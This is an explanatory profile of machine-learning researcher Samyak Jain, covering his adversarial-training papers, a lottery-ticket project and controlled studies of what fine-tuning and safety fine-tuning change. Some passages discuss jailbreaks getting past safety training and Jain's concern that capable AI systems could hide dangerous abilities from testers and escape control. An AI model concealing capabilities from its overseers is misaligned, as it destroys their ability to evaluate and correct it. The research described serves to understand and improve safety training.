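# Samyak Jain: from adversarial robustness to the study of fine-tuning

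## Education, research posts and stated reasons for working on AI safety

Samyak Jain is a machine-learning researcher and PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley. His early papers are about how to keep image classifiers accurate when someone has deliberately altered the images. His later papers are mostly about what changes inside a language model when its developers train it further, for instance to decline harmful requests.

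On 3 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Samyak Jain* page listed Dawn Song and Stuart Russell as Jain's PhD advisers. Both are professors of electrical engineering and computer sciences at Berkeley. Song works on deep learning and computer security, and Russell wrote a standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* page.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI and other technologies, supports Jain through the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety. Jain and Jared Moore of Stanford are the two members of the fellowship's class of 2025. According to FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page, the fellowship provides tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year at an American university, and $10,000 for research expenses. As of October 2026, FLI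 also asks fellows to acknowledge its assessment that moving to a company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence, and is not pushing for strong binding regulation, is a net negative for humanity. Fellows who take such a job within two years of the fellowship must give half their pay to charity. Jain's own statements contain no position on the assessment, and the page does not show whether the class of 2025 agreed to the same wording.

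Sources disagree about Jain's present post only because some are older. In October 2025 Jain's homepage and CV still described him as a research fellow at Microsoft Research India. The Future of Life Institute's biography, which places him at Berkeley, was online by February 2026 and still there in December, so it is the better guide, but it is almost the only source for the Berkeley post. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group with Russell on its faculty, did not include Jain in its list of graduate students in September 2026, but this means little because parts of the page are clearly out of date (one professor's entry still invites applications for autumn 2024).

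There is also no Berkeley paper to consult. The dblp page for Samyak Jain, last updated in February 2026, lists nothing by him with Song or Russell. The page combines several people of the same name, so papers on wheat disease and fruit ripeness appear alongside those on fine-tuning. Its 2025 entries cover children's face recognition, graph data and financial question answering, and none shares a co-author with Jain's known work. His latest identifiable papers there therefore date from 2024.

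### Basic concepts

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own adjustable numbers, called *weights*, adds up the results and passes on a single number. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each of which slightly reduces the network's error on some examples. The weights then stay fixed, but the numbers that the neurons pass on, called *activations*, vary with the input. A chatbot uses the same weights to process a request for a bread recipe and a request for a bomb recipe, but its activations differ, and a researcher can compare them to see where the model starts to treat the two requests differently.

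Developers usually train a language model in stages. In *pre-training*, the first and longest stage, the model learns from a broad range of text and acquires most of its abilities. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more specific set of data. *Safety fine-tuning* trains the model to decline harmful requests, and a *jailbreak* is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. Much of Jain's work relies on the concept of a *capability*, a task that a model can perform whether or not its usual outputs show it. For example, a model that declines to explain how to pick a lock may still be able to explain it.

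An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In images, the change can be too small for a person to notice, so a classifier might label a picture a ship when it still looks like a dog. The usual defence, adversarial training, generates such examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly.

Both problems raise the question of what happens inside the model. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to answer it by explaining a model's behaviour through its internal computations. Testing outputs can establish that a model declines a request, but it cannot by itself show whether the model has lost the relevant ability or has kept it and learned when not to use it.

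### From Varanasi to Berkeley

Jain studied computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology (BHU) Varanasi from August 2018 to May 2023, on an integrated bachelor's and master's course. From May 2020, he was also a research intern in R. Venkatesh Babu's Vision and AI Lab at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, where he stayed for three years. He held a summer research fellowship from the Indian government in 2020. With Babu and Sravanti Addepalli, he developed methods for making image classifiers resist adversarial examples, and most of his early papers come from this collaboration.

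He also worked with Tanima Dutta on the robustness of vision transformers, a type of image model. dblp lists a second 2024 paper by a Samyak Jain and Dutta, on attacks that insert false nodes into a network of linked data. His CV and homepage do not include it, but the shared co-author makes it likely that this is the same Jain.

From May to August 2021, Jain worked with Debarghya Ghoshdastidar at the Technical University of Munich, studying how linear autoencoders learn. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, typically after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer, and the linear version is simple enough that equations can often describe its training. Jain's CV mentions a DAAD-WISE scholarship from the German government, which presumably paid for the visit. His publications include no paper on the project, but *learning dynamics*, the way a network's weights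 and behaviour change during training, later became the centre of his research.

Jain turned to language models right after the degree. Between May and October 2023, Jain was an intern in David Krueger's AI safety lab at the University of Cambridge, supported by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which funds and assists university research on existential risks. (Krueger has since moved to the University of Montreal.) The main result was *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2024), which found that fine-tuning tends to leave a model's capabilities in place under a thin learned "wrapper".

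In October 2023 he moved to Five AI, a British self-driving technology company, and the Torr Vision Group at the University of Oxford, where Puneet Dokania was his mentor until June 2024. His research there narrowed to safety. Jain, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-Tuning?* that safety fine-tuning separates safe from unsafe requests in a model's activations, and that jailbreaks end up closer to the safe ones. Lubana, then at the University of Michigan and Harvard, co-authored both fine-tuning papers. Jain also gave a talk on the pitfalls of safety fine-tuning at the ETH Zurich AI Center in February 2024.

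Jain's later work on text is related to the earlier work on images. A jailbreak is to a language model roughly what an adversarial example is to an image classifier, an input built to make training fail, and the abstract of Jain's safety paper gives the jailbreak as an example of an "adversarial input". The approach changed, from mostly seeking better defences in Bangalore, which can be scored on a benchmark, to seeking explanations in Cambridge and Oxford.

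### The lottery ticket project

In July 2024 Jain joined Microsoft Research India as a research fellow under Navin Goyal. According to Jain's CV, the project was to use interpretability tools to understand why "lottery tickets" exist in neural networks.

The term comes from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). Networks usually have far more weights than they seem to need, and researchers can often delete, or "prune", a large share of them after training with little loss of accuracy. This does not show that the smaller network could have been trained from the start. To test that, researchers record a network's random starting weights, train and prune the network, reset the surviving weights to their recorded values, and train this smaller network alone. According to *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024), the hypothesis is that the full network contains a subnetwork that, when trained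 alone from those original values, reaches similar accuracy in the same number of training steps or fewer. Such a subnetwork is called a "winning ticket". The survey also describes a stronger version, in which some subnetworks of a random network perform impressively before any training.

On this view, a network with more neurons is more likely to have some that start out well placed, just as buying more lottery tickets improves the chance of winning. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) describes the common belief in terms of "fortuitous initial conditions" that make training easier. This term doesn't explain what makes the initial conditions fortuitous, which is the question Jain's project addresses.

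The first of two findings reported in the CV is that the neurons which form winning tickets already have a high projection onto the final model before training begins. A neuron's weights can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and the projection of one arrow onto another measures how far the first extends in the direction of the second. The CV does not define the measure exactly, but it probably means that these neurons' arrows point, by chance, partly towards where training will take them.

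The second finding is that a high projection makes the neuron's norm (the length of its arrow) grow exponentially, so these neurons converge sooner.

A simplified case helps to see why growth might be exponential. It is a standard exercise, not Jain's derivation. Take a neuron with incoming weights *w* and a single outgoing weight *a*, so that for an input *x* it contributes *a*(*w*·*x*) to the network's output. Suppose all weights start very small. The network's output is then close to zero, and its error is nearly the whole of the correct answer *y*. Let *c* be the average of *y* times *x* over the training data, which is the direction in input space that matters for the task, and let *p* be the projection of *w* onto that direction. Under gradient descent with very small steps and a squared error, the two quantities drive each other, up to a constant that depends on the learning rate:

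d*p*/d*t* = |*c*| *a*  and  d*a*/d*t* = |*c*| *p*

Adding the two equations shows that *p* + *a* grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so that

*p*(*t*) + *a*(*t*) = (*p*₀ + *a*₀) e^(|*c*|*t*)

where *p*₀ and *a*₀ are the starting values (take both as positive). The part of *w* that points in other directions does not grow. Suppose one neuron starts with *p*₀ + *a*₀ = 0.1 and another with 0.01. When the first has reached 1, the second is still at 0.1. By then the first may already be supplying most of the correct answer, which shrinks the error and, with it, the force that was making the second neuron grow. The late neuron stays small, and pruning it costs little. A modest difference at the start thus becomes a lasting division between neurons that matter and neurons that do not.

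Real networks are not linear and have many layers, so the exercise only makes Jain's second finding plausible. *Feature Purification* (2020), a theoretical study of adversarial training, gives more support by describing a similar process in a different system. If a neuron's random initialization sufficiently favours one feature of the data, its alignment with that feature grows faster than its alignment with any other, until that feature dominates. With *d* features and at least *d*^1.001 neurons, only slightly more than the number of features, every feature has at least one such neuron and at most about *d*^0.01 candidates.

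*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds much the same in networks that learn addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and by the end one frequency dominates. In this setting the frequencies within a neuron evolve independently, and the paper proves that the random start determines which one dominates. A frequency grows faster when it is better aligned and aligns faster as it grows, a feedback close to the pattern Jain reports.

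Jain describes his own two findings in two lines of his CV. Neither the CV nor his homepage lists a paper on the project, and dblp lists none by Jain with Goyal and none by Jain on lottery tickets. Without a paper, readers cannot tell which networks he examined, how large the effect was or how he separated cause from effect. The last point matters especially for the first finding. If a neuron grows mainly along the direction in which it already points, its final weights will resemble its initial ones whatever the reason for its growth, and a high projection would then be partly a by-product of winning. One could test this directly by turning the starting weights of losing neurons towards the final model and checking whether those neurons begin to win. The findings are best treated as a plausible hypothesis.

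Research on this question has since grown. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) combines lottery tickets with interpretability in small models, as Jain's project set out to do. Others doubt that lottery tickets are the right explanation for the success of large networks. *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization* (Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner, 2026) compares them with a rival explanation, which it calls escape dimensions. If large networks succeed mainly for reasons other than lucky subnetworks, a correct account of winning neurons would explain less about deep learning than the lottery metaphor suggests.

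### Stated views on AI risk and research method

Jain has written little about his motives. The fullest statement is a short, undated text on a second Future of Life Institute page, also titled *Samyak Jain*, for the institute's community of researchers on AI existential safety. It lists his affiliation as Microsoft Research, where he started in July 2024, but describes the study of safety fine-tuning and jailbreaks, which appeared that same month, as current work. Mid-2024 is a reasonable guess for its date, unless someone updated the affiliation later.

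Jain argues that researchers do not understand well how current models carry out tasks. Large language models have surprising capabilities, some of which appear only in very specific scenarios, so it is extremely hard to estimate reliably whether a given capability is present. Superintelligent systems could learn extremely dangerous capabilities "while successfully hiding them from us in normal scenarios". As systems become more intelligent, they might surpass people both in what they can do and in finding ways of not expressing it. Jain writes that this could prove fatal and that "we could lose control".

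The first of the two claims here has stronger evidence than the second. It is that a test can miss a capability because nobody tried the input that brings it out. Jain's own experiments bear on this directly. In the Cambridge study, a capability that fine-tuning seemed to have removed could return after a few steps of further training, so a test of the fine-tuned model's outputs would have missed it. The second claim is that a system can hide an ability, which would require it to recognise in some sense that it is being observed and behave differently for that reason. The wrapper result does not depend on this. The small models in that study were not deliberately concealing anything; their training had changed which capability they used. The experiments therefore strengthen the case that hidden capabilities are possible and hard to rule out, but the claim that systems will hide them deliberately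 is a prediction in this text.

The same statement gives a practical reason for the research, which is that knowing how safety fine-tuning works and how jailbreaks get past it could help people design better safety training and explain why fine-tuning "is not sufficient" to make current language models safer. This aim is more modest than preventing a loss of control, and experiments on existing models can test it.

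Jain describes how he thinks such research should proceed on his homepage, in a text from his time at Microsoft, between July 2024 and October 2025. He believes in using "toy setups" to develop hypotheses about what people observe in real systems, and then testing those hypotheses at scale. He wants to combine learning theory, the mathematical study of how and when learning works, with mechanistic interpretability. The puzzles he names include phase transitions, in which a network's behaviour changes abruptly during training, and simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to prefer simple patterns. He also lists several safety topics, including reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

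Toy setups are attractive because they give researchers control. Nobody has a full list of what a commercial language model learned from its training text, so a claim that fine-tuning removed some ability is hard to check. A researcher who builds a small artificial task knows what the model had to learn, can change one ingredient at a time and can feasibly repeat the training many times. But the result may not carry over to large models. A small model trained on an artificial language may learn a shortcut that a large one would not, or lack the complexity that makes the large one hard to control.

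The second half of Jain's method is meant to deal with this, and his record on it is mixed. In their conference poster for *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues present the controlled setting as a way to "generate plausible hypotheses" and report checking some of the claims on Llama models, Meta's downloadable language models. Those had 7 and 8 billion parameters, which made them far larger than the toy models but far smaller than the leading systems of the time. The lottery ticket work has no published test at any scale.

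The newest text is the fellowship biography, a shorter, third-person account that was online by February 2026. According to it, Jain is now interested in learning dynamics and "the priors at initialization", which together allow networks to generalize well, and he believes that understanding generalization is critical for designing models aligned with human values. Generalizing means performing well on inputs that were not part of training. A prior here is a network's leaning towards some solutions over others before it has seen any data, which comes from its architecture and random starting weights. The biography contains no argument for the link between generalization and alignment, but the safety research suggests one. Developers can train a model to refuse only a limited number of harmful requests, so its response to the rest depends on how it generalizes. A jailbreak succeeds when the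 model's training to refuse does not generalize to the request.

This also explains how a project on lottery tickets fits into a career in AI safety. If a network's starting weights determine which neurons win, they may also help determine how the network generalizes from its examples. The extent of their influence is disputed. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that training filters the initial prior, and that regularizers (adjustments to training that discourage overfitting) that improve generalization also erase the influence of the starting weights. If so, the priors that interest Jain would matter most in networks that generalize less well, and a theory of safe generalization would have to consider the training process at least as closely as the starting weights.

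## Experiments on making image classifiers robust

Four of Jain's five papers on image models rely on adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates the method as two optimization problems, one inside the other:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and f_θ is the classifier with weights θ. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, and its size ‖δ‖ may not exceed ε, the perturbation bound. In these papers ‖δ‖ is usually the largest change to any single pixel value, so a bound of 8/255 means that no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The loss L is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, and E is the average over the training images.

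The inner step (the maximum) holds the weights fixed and searches for the most damaging change to each image. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

x ← Π[ x + α · sign(∇ₓL) ]

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss, α is the size of the move, and Π returns any value outside the bound to within it. The outer step (the minimum) then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images. Training alternates between altering the images and adjusting θ, and with ten attack steps per batch it takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

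Jain and his co-authors mostly compared their work with two refinements of adversarial training. TRADES trains on the clean image and adds a penalty when the prediction changes under attack. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also shifts the weights slightly in a harmful direction before each update, which favours solutions that still work when the weights change a little. The main test sets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. The attack was often AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

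### Random features

In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness Using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2021), Addepalli, Jain and colleagues made part of the classifier random. Addepalli, Jain and Gaurang Sriramanan share first authorship. The paper appeared in the 2021 workshop proceedings of CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, though Jain's homepage dates it to 2022.

Their network computes an average and a spread for each internal feature, draws 100 random samples, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. If too few samples agree, it rejects the image. On CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues report 56.16% accuracy on the attacked images that the network accepted, against 53.01% for AWP with a comparable rejection rule. The gain came from rejecting more mistakes, since the network accepted and correctly classified 43.16% of test images under every attack, slightly fewer than AWP's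 44.06%.

### Attacks that change what an image shows

A person sees no real difference in a CIFAR-10 image attacked within a bound of 8/255, but at 16/255 the attack can start to change what the image shows. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog that comes to look partly like a deer. Standard adversarial training still uses the label "frog", which teaches the network to ignore real evidence of a deer and makes it less accurate on ordinary images too. In the paper's experiments, doubling the training bound from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy from 81.12% to 64.93% for PGD training and from 80.47% to 71.63% for AWP.

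Addepalli and Jain, who share first authorship, call the label a person would give an image its *oracle* label. Ideally a classifier would keep its answer when the oracle label stays the same and change it when the label changes. Asking people to label every attack during training is impractical, so their method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT), constructs attacks that should mostly be of a known type:

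1. Training starts at a quarter of the final bound (4/255 if the final bound is 16/255), stays there for the first quarter of the run and then raises the bound steadily.
2. Up to three quarters of the final bound, the method assumes that no attack changes the oracle label. The network learns to make the same prediction for the attacked image as for the clean one.
3. Above that level, the method alternates between two kinds of update. One starts from an attack at a reference bound at least as large as the final one, with no restriction on how the result looks. Attacks on robust networks tend to resemble another class, so the network's own prediction for this image, f(x + δ̂), stands in for a person's judgement. The method then cuts the change back to the current bound and trains the network towards the blend α·f(x) + (1 − α)·f(x + δ̂).
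4. The other kind of update uses an attack that maximizes L − λ·LPIPS, where LPIPS measures how different two images look, using a network's internal features. The penalty keeps the altered image close to the original in appearance, so the target is again the prediction for the clean image.

Suppose the network gives the strongly attacked frog a 60% probability of being a deer, and α is 0.8. The target for the milder version then includes a 12% probability of "deer", plus whatever small share the clean image had.

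To test large changes, the team used Square and Ray-S, two gradient-free attacks that usually don't change the oracle label. With a WideResNet-34-10, a fairly large network, OA-AT scored 35.31% on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, against 30.87% for AWP. It also did better at the usual 8/255, with almost the same clean accuracy. OA-AT also beat AWP on CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On a smaller network, it also beat PGD training, TRADES and three methods that vary the strength of the attack during training.

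The team's ablations, which removed parts of the method one by one, complicate the explanation. Removing both the blended target and the LPIPS penalty lowered clean accuracy on the smaller network from 80.24% to 77.16%. But accuracy against Square at 16/255 rose slightly, from 31.16% to 32.01%, compared with only 28.51% for AWP. The oracle-based parts therefore seem mainly to protect clean accuracy, while much of the resistance to large changes comes from other parts of the method, perhaps the rising bound or the stronger weight perturbations.

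Image contrast provides better support for the oracle account. In the examples the team inspected, attacks changed the apparent subject of low-contrast images more easily, and OA-AT's advantage over AWP was greater on high-contrast images. One would expect this if the network had learned to resist the changes that leave the label intact.

### Why augmentation had helped so little

Data augmentation alters training images in ways that preserve their class, for instance by cropping them or changing their colours. Ordinary classifiers benefit a lot from strong versions such as AutoAugment, which combines many such changes. Adversarial training needs even more data, so it ought to benefit more, yet earlier researchers had found little or no gain. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, explain the puzzle with a known inequality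 from research on learning across different kinds of data:

test error ≤ error on augmented images + ½ · (distance between augmented and test images) + λ

The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best single classifier for both kinds of image. The variety from augmentation reduces overfitting, but it also increases the distance. This may matter little in ordinary training, because a darkened cat still has the shape of a cat. But an attack works on pixels, and the attack on a darkened cat can look quite different from the attack on a normal one. Adversarial training is also a harder task, so a small network has less capacity left for unusual images. In the team's test, training with AutoAugment cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 48.11% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

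Their remedy, DAJAT, uses the network's batch-normalization layers. Such a layer subtracts the average activation in a batch, divides by the spread, and then applies a learned scale and shift. DAJAT keeps two sets of these values, one for simple augmentations (crops and flips) and one for AutoAugment, and shares all other weights. The normalization can then compensate for differences in brightness or contrast while the rest of the network learns from all the images. At test time the network uses only the set for simple augmentations, which are closer to real test images. DAJAT also penalizes disagreement between predictions for different versions of the same image. To offset the extra computation from the added images, it uses two attack steps instead of ten, with a perturbation bound that rises during training.

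Addepalli and Jain share first authorship here too. The results below are for WideResNet-34-10, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at 8/255. For these results, DAJAT uses two AutoAugment versions of each image.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AWP, improved baseline | 85.36% | 56.17% | 62.73% | 29.59% |
| OA-AT | 85.32% | 58.04% | 65.73% | 30.35% |
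| DAJAT | 88.90% | 56.96% | 68.74% | 31.30% |

DAJAT mainly improves clean accuracy. Its gains in robust accuracy over AWP are modest on both CIFAR datasets, though the smaller network gained almost five points on Imagenette, which has few training images.

The separate normalization is clearly essential to the recipe. With a single set of normalization numbers and three AutoAugment versions per image, robust accuracy on the smaller CIFAR-10 model fell from 51.81% to 43.57%. When the team also removed the penalty for disagreement, robust accuracy fell to 4.20%, while clean accuracy was still 75.64%. This collapse looks more like a failure of training than a mismatch between augmented and test images, and Addepalli and colleagues say that a single set makes it harder for the network to converge. The ablation is therefore stronger evidence that separate normalization helps than it is for any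 explanation of why.

### Averaging copies of a model

*DART* (Jain, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023), with Jain and Addepalli again as equal first authors, is about robustness to ordinary changes in the data rather than to an attacker. Networks often rely on *spurious features*, patterns that go with a label in the training data but do not define it. For example, a classifier may recognize cows by the grass behind them and fail when the cow is on a beach. *DART* tried to reduce this reliance by training several copies of a network and merging them.

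DART stands for Diversify-Aggregate-Repeat Training. The team first trains one network on a mixture of augmentations, usually for half of the run. They then make several copies and train each on a different augmentation or source of images. After a set number of epochs (passes through the data), they average the copies' weights, restart every copy from the average and repeat. The shared start matters because averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. In one experiment with a constant learning rate, the copies split after only 50 epochs of common training and trained separately until epoch 500. The network with their averaged weights had an accuracy of 0%.

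DART's gains were small on ordinary test images. It reached 86.46% on CIFAR-100, compared with 85.57% for a single network trained on the same mixture of augmentations. The gains were larger on DomainBed, a collection of tests in which a model is trained on several kinds of image, such as photographs and paintings, and then tested on a new kind, such as sketches. The team combined DART with ordinary training and with SWAD, which averages the weights of one network at different points in its training.

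| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 77.5% | 85.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 63.3% |
| Ordinary training + DART | 78.5% | 87.3% | 70.1% | 48.7% | 45.8% | 66.1% |
| SWAD | 79.1% | 88.1% | 70.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 66.9% |
| SWAD + DART | 80.3% | 88.9% | 71.9% | 51.3% | 47.1% | 67.9% |

SWAD alone beat DART alone, so averaging weights from a single run gives much of the benefit. Adding DART to SWAD still improved results on every test set.

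The theoretical argument uses a very simple network. Each training image has one patch with a real feature of its class and one patch of random noise. A network can classify a training image correctly by memorizing its noise, but this won't help with new images. If each of m copies of the network memorizes independent noise, averaging their weights cancels much of it.

Ordinary training learns a noise patch in time of order n / (σ₀^(q−2) · σ^q), where n is the number of images, σ₀ the size of the random starting weights, σ the strength of the noise, and q, at least 3, an exponent in the network's activation function. Averaging m copies at the end multiplies this time by m. Averaging midway and restarting instead replaces σ₀ in the formula with σ/(m√d), where d is the number of dimensions in a patch. This is usually smaller, so for q above 3 the noise has to grow again from a weaker start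 and the network takes longer to learn it. As in the later lottery ticket project, a feature's size at the start determines how soon the network learns it.

The argument is stronger for memorized noise than for grass behind cows. Noise differs from image to image, but several copies could all learn the same background, and averaging would then preserve it. Jain and colleagues treat spurious features as a combination of the two kinds of patch, but their three propositions cover each kind only on its own. One experiment fits the memorization account. On CIFAR-100, the single network began to get worse after 300 epochs, while DART's gains held or grew with longer training. But DART also improved accuracy by 0.9 points on average when every copy used the same augmentation, so diversity from augmentation cannot fully explain its success.

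### What robustness scores can show

By 2026 the adversarial results above were well behind the best. In April, RobustBench, a public leaderboard, listed a top robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from a 2024 model trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Its top CIFAR-100 model, from 2023, scored 42.66%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), published in June, still ranks the same two models first. Both models are much larger than the networks in Jain's papers and were trained on far more data, so the gap is a poor measure of the difference in training methods.

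*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but this is hard to compare with the leaderboard because it is for a randomized network tested with a different version of AutoAttack. Robust models are also still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found an average gap of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 between robust models and ordinary models of the same or similar design.

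A robust accuracy score is an upper limit on a model's robustness, because a stronger attack may lower it. MeanSparse, a modification of the leading CIFAR-10 model, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to it. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, invites such attacks because designers may otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack.

Even an accurate score doesn't show why a model resists an attack. The model may rely on features that small changes cannot disturb, or its gradients may have become useless for working out how to change the pixels. Researchers call the second case *gradient masking*, and it gives no real protection against an attacker who finds a way around it. Ablations help to identify which parts of a method raise the score, but they don't show what the network has learned to compute.

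Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, looked for a cause of gradient masking inside the model. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to set how much each patch influences the others. The attention step applies softmax, which exponentiates a set of scores and scales the results into weights that sum to one. If one score is far above the rest, the other weights become too small for the computer to store, so they round to zero and the gradients through them vanish. A gap of little more than 100 is enough in 32-bit arithmetic, and Jain and Dutta found gaps of several hundred in the last attention block of an ordinary vision transformer.

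They therefore shrink the scores before the softmax, with a separate factor for each attention block, and fix these factors before the attack begins. On CIFAR-10 this reduced a model's accuracy under PGD from 61.10% to 58.01%. Multiplying the scores by 10 instead raised it to 66.78%, which fits the explanation. It is harder to explain why dividing every score by 10,000, which should make attention almost uniform, lowered clean accuracy only from 87.43% to 86.23%. Rescaling also changes the model slightly, so the lower PGD accuracies were not measured on exactly the same network.

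Even without rescaling, AutoAttack shows that the original scores were too high. One model had 59.12% accuracy under PGD but only 53.14% under AutoAttack. When Jain and Dutta added periodic rescaling to its training, its PGD score fell to 58.12% but its AutoAttack score rose to 56.61%, so a comparison by PGD alone would have favored the less robust version.

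## Controlled experiments on what fine-tuning changes

In their Cambridge study, which appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, Jain and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning creates new capabilities or only adjusts the ones that a model already has. For example, if developers fine-tune a language model until it stops writing violent stories, training may have deleted the ability, strengthened another ability that now takes over, or left the old ability intact and added a small change that suppresses it. The study tried to tell these cases apart.

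Jain shares first authorship with Lubana and Robert Kirk of University College London, and Krueger was the main senior adviser. Lubana conceived the project, Jain led the experiments, and Kirk ran the part on short stories.

### Models with known abilities

The team used small models whose abilities they knew in advance, in keeping with Jain's preference for toy setups. They did not claim that these models were accurate small-scale versions of a chatbot.

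The experiments used three settings, each a little closer to ordinary language than the last. The first used Tracr, a software library that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A Tracr model can count the letter *a* because someone wrote that program into it, and researchers can see which parts of the network do the counting.

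The main experiments used strings generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for repeatedly replacing one symbol with others, where each possible replacement has a fixed probability. A transformer with about 3 million parameters learned five families of tasks on these strings, including counting how often a letter appears and finding the position of its sixth occurrence. Special symbols at the start of each string specified the task. The model had to learn its abilities from data, but the team still controlled exactly what the data contained.

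The third setting was TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and labelled with features such as dialogue or a plot twist. The models in this setting had 91 million parameters and could write several coherent paragraphs from an instruction.

The study also needed a definition of "capability" that does not depend on what the model outputs. Jain and colleagues split each input into a part that identifies the task and a part x_d that holds the data. A model M has the capability to compute a function f if, for every input x of the relevant kind, there is some layer l where

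Read_l(M(x)) = f(x_d)

Read_l is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the activations at that layer. A model that computes the right count in a middle layer but outputs a different number still has the capability. This makes capabilities harder to lose than they would be if the model had to show them in its output.

Fine-tuning may then turn f into g(f(x_d)), where g further changes the result. When g is small and is located in a few identifiable parts of the network, the team calls it a wrapper.

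### A shortcut for counting

One experiment shows how a wrapper can arise. In pre-training, the model had to count the letter *a* in 99.9% of the counting examples and *b* in the other 0.1%. After 200,000 training steps, it counted *a* with 100% accuracy and *b* with 27.1%. The team then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to count only *b*, using strings built to contain exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could therefore get every answer right by counting *a* and adding one.

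The fine-tuned model scored 100% on new strings with the same pattern and 0% on strings without it, where its accuracy at counting *a* had also dropped, to 17.5%. Anyone who tested it only on strings like those in its fine-tuning data would conclude that it had learned to count *b*. The team calls counting *a* only *weakly relevant* to the new task, because a small change on top of it fitted the fine-tuning data but not the task in general. A capability is *strongly relevant* if such a change works everywhere.

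The outcome depended heavily on the pre-training data. The table gives accuracy on strings without the pattern after 10,000 fine-tuning steps at a learning rate (the size of each step) of 10⁻⁵.

| Share of *b* in pre-training | Fine-tuning strings with the pattern | Counting *b* | Counting *a* |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | None | 99.8% | 10.2% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 85.7% | 6.6% |
| 0.1% | All | 0% | 17.5% |
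| 30% | None | 100% | 97.5% |
| 30% | 80% | 100% | 87.4% |
| 30% | All | 19.6% | 41.2% |

A model that had often been trained on counting *b* mostly did not use the shortcut, unless the shortcut worked every time. In that case, its accuracy on a task it had already learned fell from 99.9% to 19.6%. Lower learning rates did less damage. At 10⁻⁶, the same model kept 73.9% accuracy on *b* and 97.6% on *a*.

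### Looking for the old ability

These scores measure only behaviour. Jain and colleagues used several methods to test whether a model that had stopped counting *a* could still count it, because each method has known weaknesses.

Pruning tests whether a few parts of the network are holding the old ability back. If L is the model's error on the old task and w is one of its weights, setting w to zero changes the error by roughly

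ΔL ≈ −w · ∂L/∂w

The team calculated w · ∂L/∂w across the network and removed the neurons with the highest values, whose removal should help the old task most. After fine-tuning with small steps on the planted pattern, removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count *a*, while accuracy on the new task fell. In a Tracr model, removing a single weight raised accuracy at counting *a* by more than 60%. Removing so little can hardly teach a network to count, so the ability must have survived fine-tuning, and the removed neurons look like the wrapper.

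To probe whether the fine-tuned network still held information about the number of *a*s, the team trained a linear classifier to predict that number from the activations after each of the network's six blocks. In most cases the classifier did about as well as it did on the original model. It did clearly worse when *b* had been rare in pre-training and fine-tuning had used the larger of the two learning rates. A successful probe shows that the network still computes something that determines the count, but not that the network uses it.

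Reverse fine-tuning measures how quickly the ability comes back. The team trained the fine-tuned model to count *a* again and compared it with a control model that had been pre-trained to count *b* and was now being trained to count *a*. The test would show very little without this control, because almost any model will learn to count *a* with training.

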